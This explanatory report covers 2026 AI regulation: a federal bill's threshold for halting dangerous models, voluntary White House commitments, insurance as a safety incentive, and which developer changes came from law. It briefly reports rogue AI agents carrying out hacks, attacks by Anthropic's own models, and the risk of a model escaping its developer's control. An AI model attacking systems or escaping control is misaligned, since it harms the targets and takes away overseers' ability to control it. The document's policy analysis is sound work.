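Critics focus on how hard the bill would make it to stop a dangerous model. Only a federal judge in Washington could order a halt, and only at the Commerce Department's request. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and big enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this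 approach lax and objects that developers might pay the evaluators.

Anthropic calls the proposals sensible and notes that it has promoted them openly since June. A high bar for halting a model prevents officials from blocking products over minor faults. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents leading developers recently disclosed had caused damage on the scale described in the bill. The test is about future risk, so the government would not have to wait for such damage. But it would have to persuade a judge that such damage was likely, and the summer's attacks might not have been enough to do that.

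According to Saxena, the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo sees support for disclosure and outside audits among both large developers and safety advocates. But none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. At that point, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Any bill that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will have to start again.

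As of December 2026, developers still don't know whether they will face state rules, federal rules or both. Some may adopt practices that every likely law would require, such as incident reporting. Others may wait, especially if they expect a new law to make what they have built for California obsolete.

### Promises to the White House

Governments have also asked developers for voluntary promises, offering little in return except a better reputation and perhaps a delay in legislation. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight commitments, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft, and Apple joined in 2024.

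*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. The companies that signed first generally did better, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety work. These companies were mostly the largest developers, which may have been more committed to safety, or better able to document it, before they signed.

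The lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the learned parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero. Some of them probably do protect their weights but haven't disclosed how, since companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their most valuable asset and may have security reasons to keep their methods secret. Wang and colleagues point out that some companies on the list don't mainly develop models, so the commitment didn't suit them well.

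Even a perfect score would not have shown that the commitments changed anything, because a company could earn points for work it had already planned. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments and explain which actions they took because of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise calls the effectiveness of the companies' safety frameworks uncertain, partly because there are no standardised outside audits.

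The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. The Associated Press reported that the six companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could provide the checks that were missing in 2023 if the companies publish enough of the results for outsiders to judge them.

### Could cheaper insurance reward safety?

Insurers could reward safe developers with lower premiums, without a government having to choose the safety measures. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when this would reduce harm. The main difficulty is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else pays for their accidents. Insurance makes AI safer only if the insurer's checks, conditions and prices do more good than moral hazard does harm. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks but states that the company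 did not fund the research.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage to other people. A safety measure that costs $20 million a year would halve the chance.

- With assets of only $3 billion, an uninsured developer expects to lose $30 million a year. The measure saves it $15 million, so it doesn't pay for it.
- With full insurance at a fair price, its premium falls from $100 million to $50 million if it adopts the measure. It saves $50 million for $20 million.
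- If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has adopted the measure, the premium stays at $100 million and the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

The example also shows why developers may not buy insurance voluntarily. Without insurance, the developer expects to lose $30 million a year, so it has little reason to pay $50 million or $100 million for full cover. Trout therefore argues that governments would have to require it. He would limit the requirement to catastrophic risks and a few major developers, and would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Each developer would then pay part of the cost of its rivals' accidents, which would give it a reason to insist that they take precautions. US nuclear operators already insure their plants through such a mutual.

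Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. A captive moves money from one part of a company to another and has no independent reason to demand better safety.

Unlike the small developer in the example, Anthropic could pay for a $10 billion accident, since it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. Liability alone would therefore give it a reason to buy the measure. Insurance would add most for disasters too expensive even for Anthropic, but few insurers could pay for those either. Trout expects insurance to add less for accidents that harm a developer's own customers, because they can already leave if a product is unsafe.

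AI insurance is also hard to price. Insurers set car premiums from millions of past accidents, but frontier AI has no comparable record, and each new model changes the risk. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. An AI insurer might give a discount to a developer with an easily checked certificate and charge full price to one with better but less familiar precautions.

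The existing insurance market is small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source put the amount much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. Even $300 million is only 3% of the loss in the example, and a discount on a policy of that size could do little to change a frontier developer's safety budget.

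### Which changes came from the law?

Several pressures reached developers at the same time in 2026. The table sets the legal incentive behind each change against other likely causes.

| Change | Legal incentive at the time | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's governance framework, May | duties in California, and EU fines from August | customers wanting proof of compliance |
| OpenAI's extension of hidden marks to audio, by July | EU code on AI-generated content | public concern about fake recordings |
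| OpenAI and Anthropic telling the Commission about their hacking incidents, July | EU duties, with fines possible within days | both were about to disclose the incidents |
| Anthropic's alignment and security changes, August | start of EU enforcement | attacks by its own models |
| Anthropic's training delay and staff moves, November | none in force, but federal bills under discussion | incidents, employees and fear of losing control of AI |

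The governance framework is probably the clearest effect of the law, since OpenAI wrote it to comply. The reports to the Commission are a more practical change. Officials confirm in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told them about the incidents before making them public. Early warning can help a regulator protect other companies. But in both cases the developers faced legal duties, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they respond to rewards.

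Researchers could try to isolate the reward's effect by comparing companies that signed the EU code with companies that have the same duties but did not sign. Meta is the obvious non-signatory to use, but one company can differ from the others in many ways. xAI allows a comparison within one company because it signed the safety chapter and rejected the rest, but it probably signed the chapter it found easiest to follow.

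A better test would be to introduce a new reward while leaving developers' duties unchanged. For example, if California restored the presumption of reasonable care for audited models, researchers could see whether developers that had declined voluntary audits started buying them and fixed what the auditors found.
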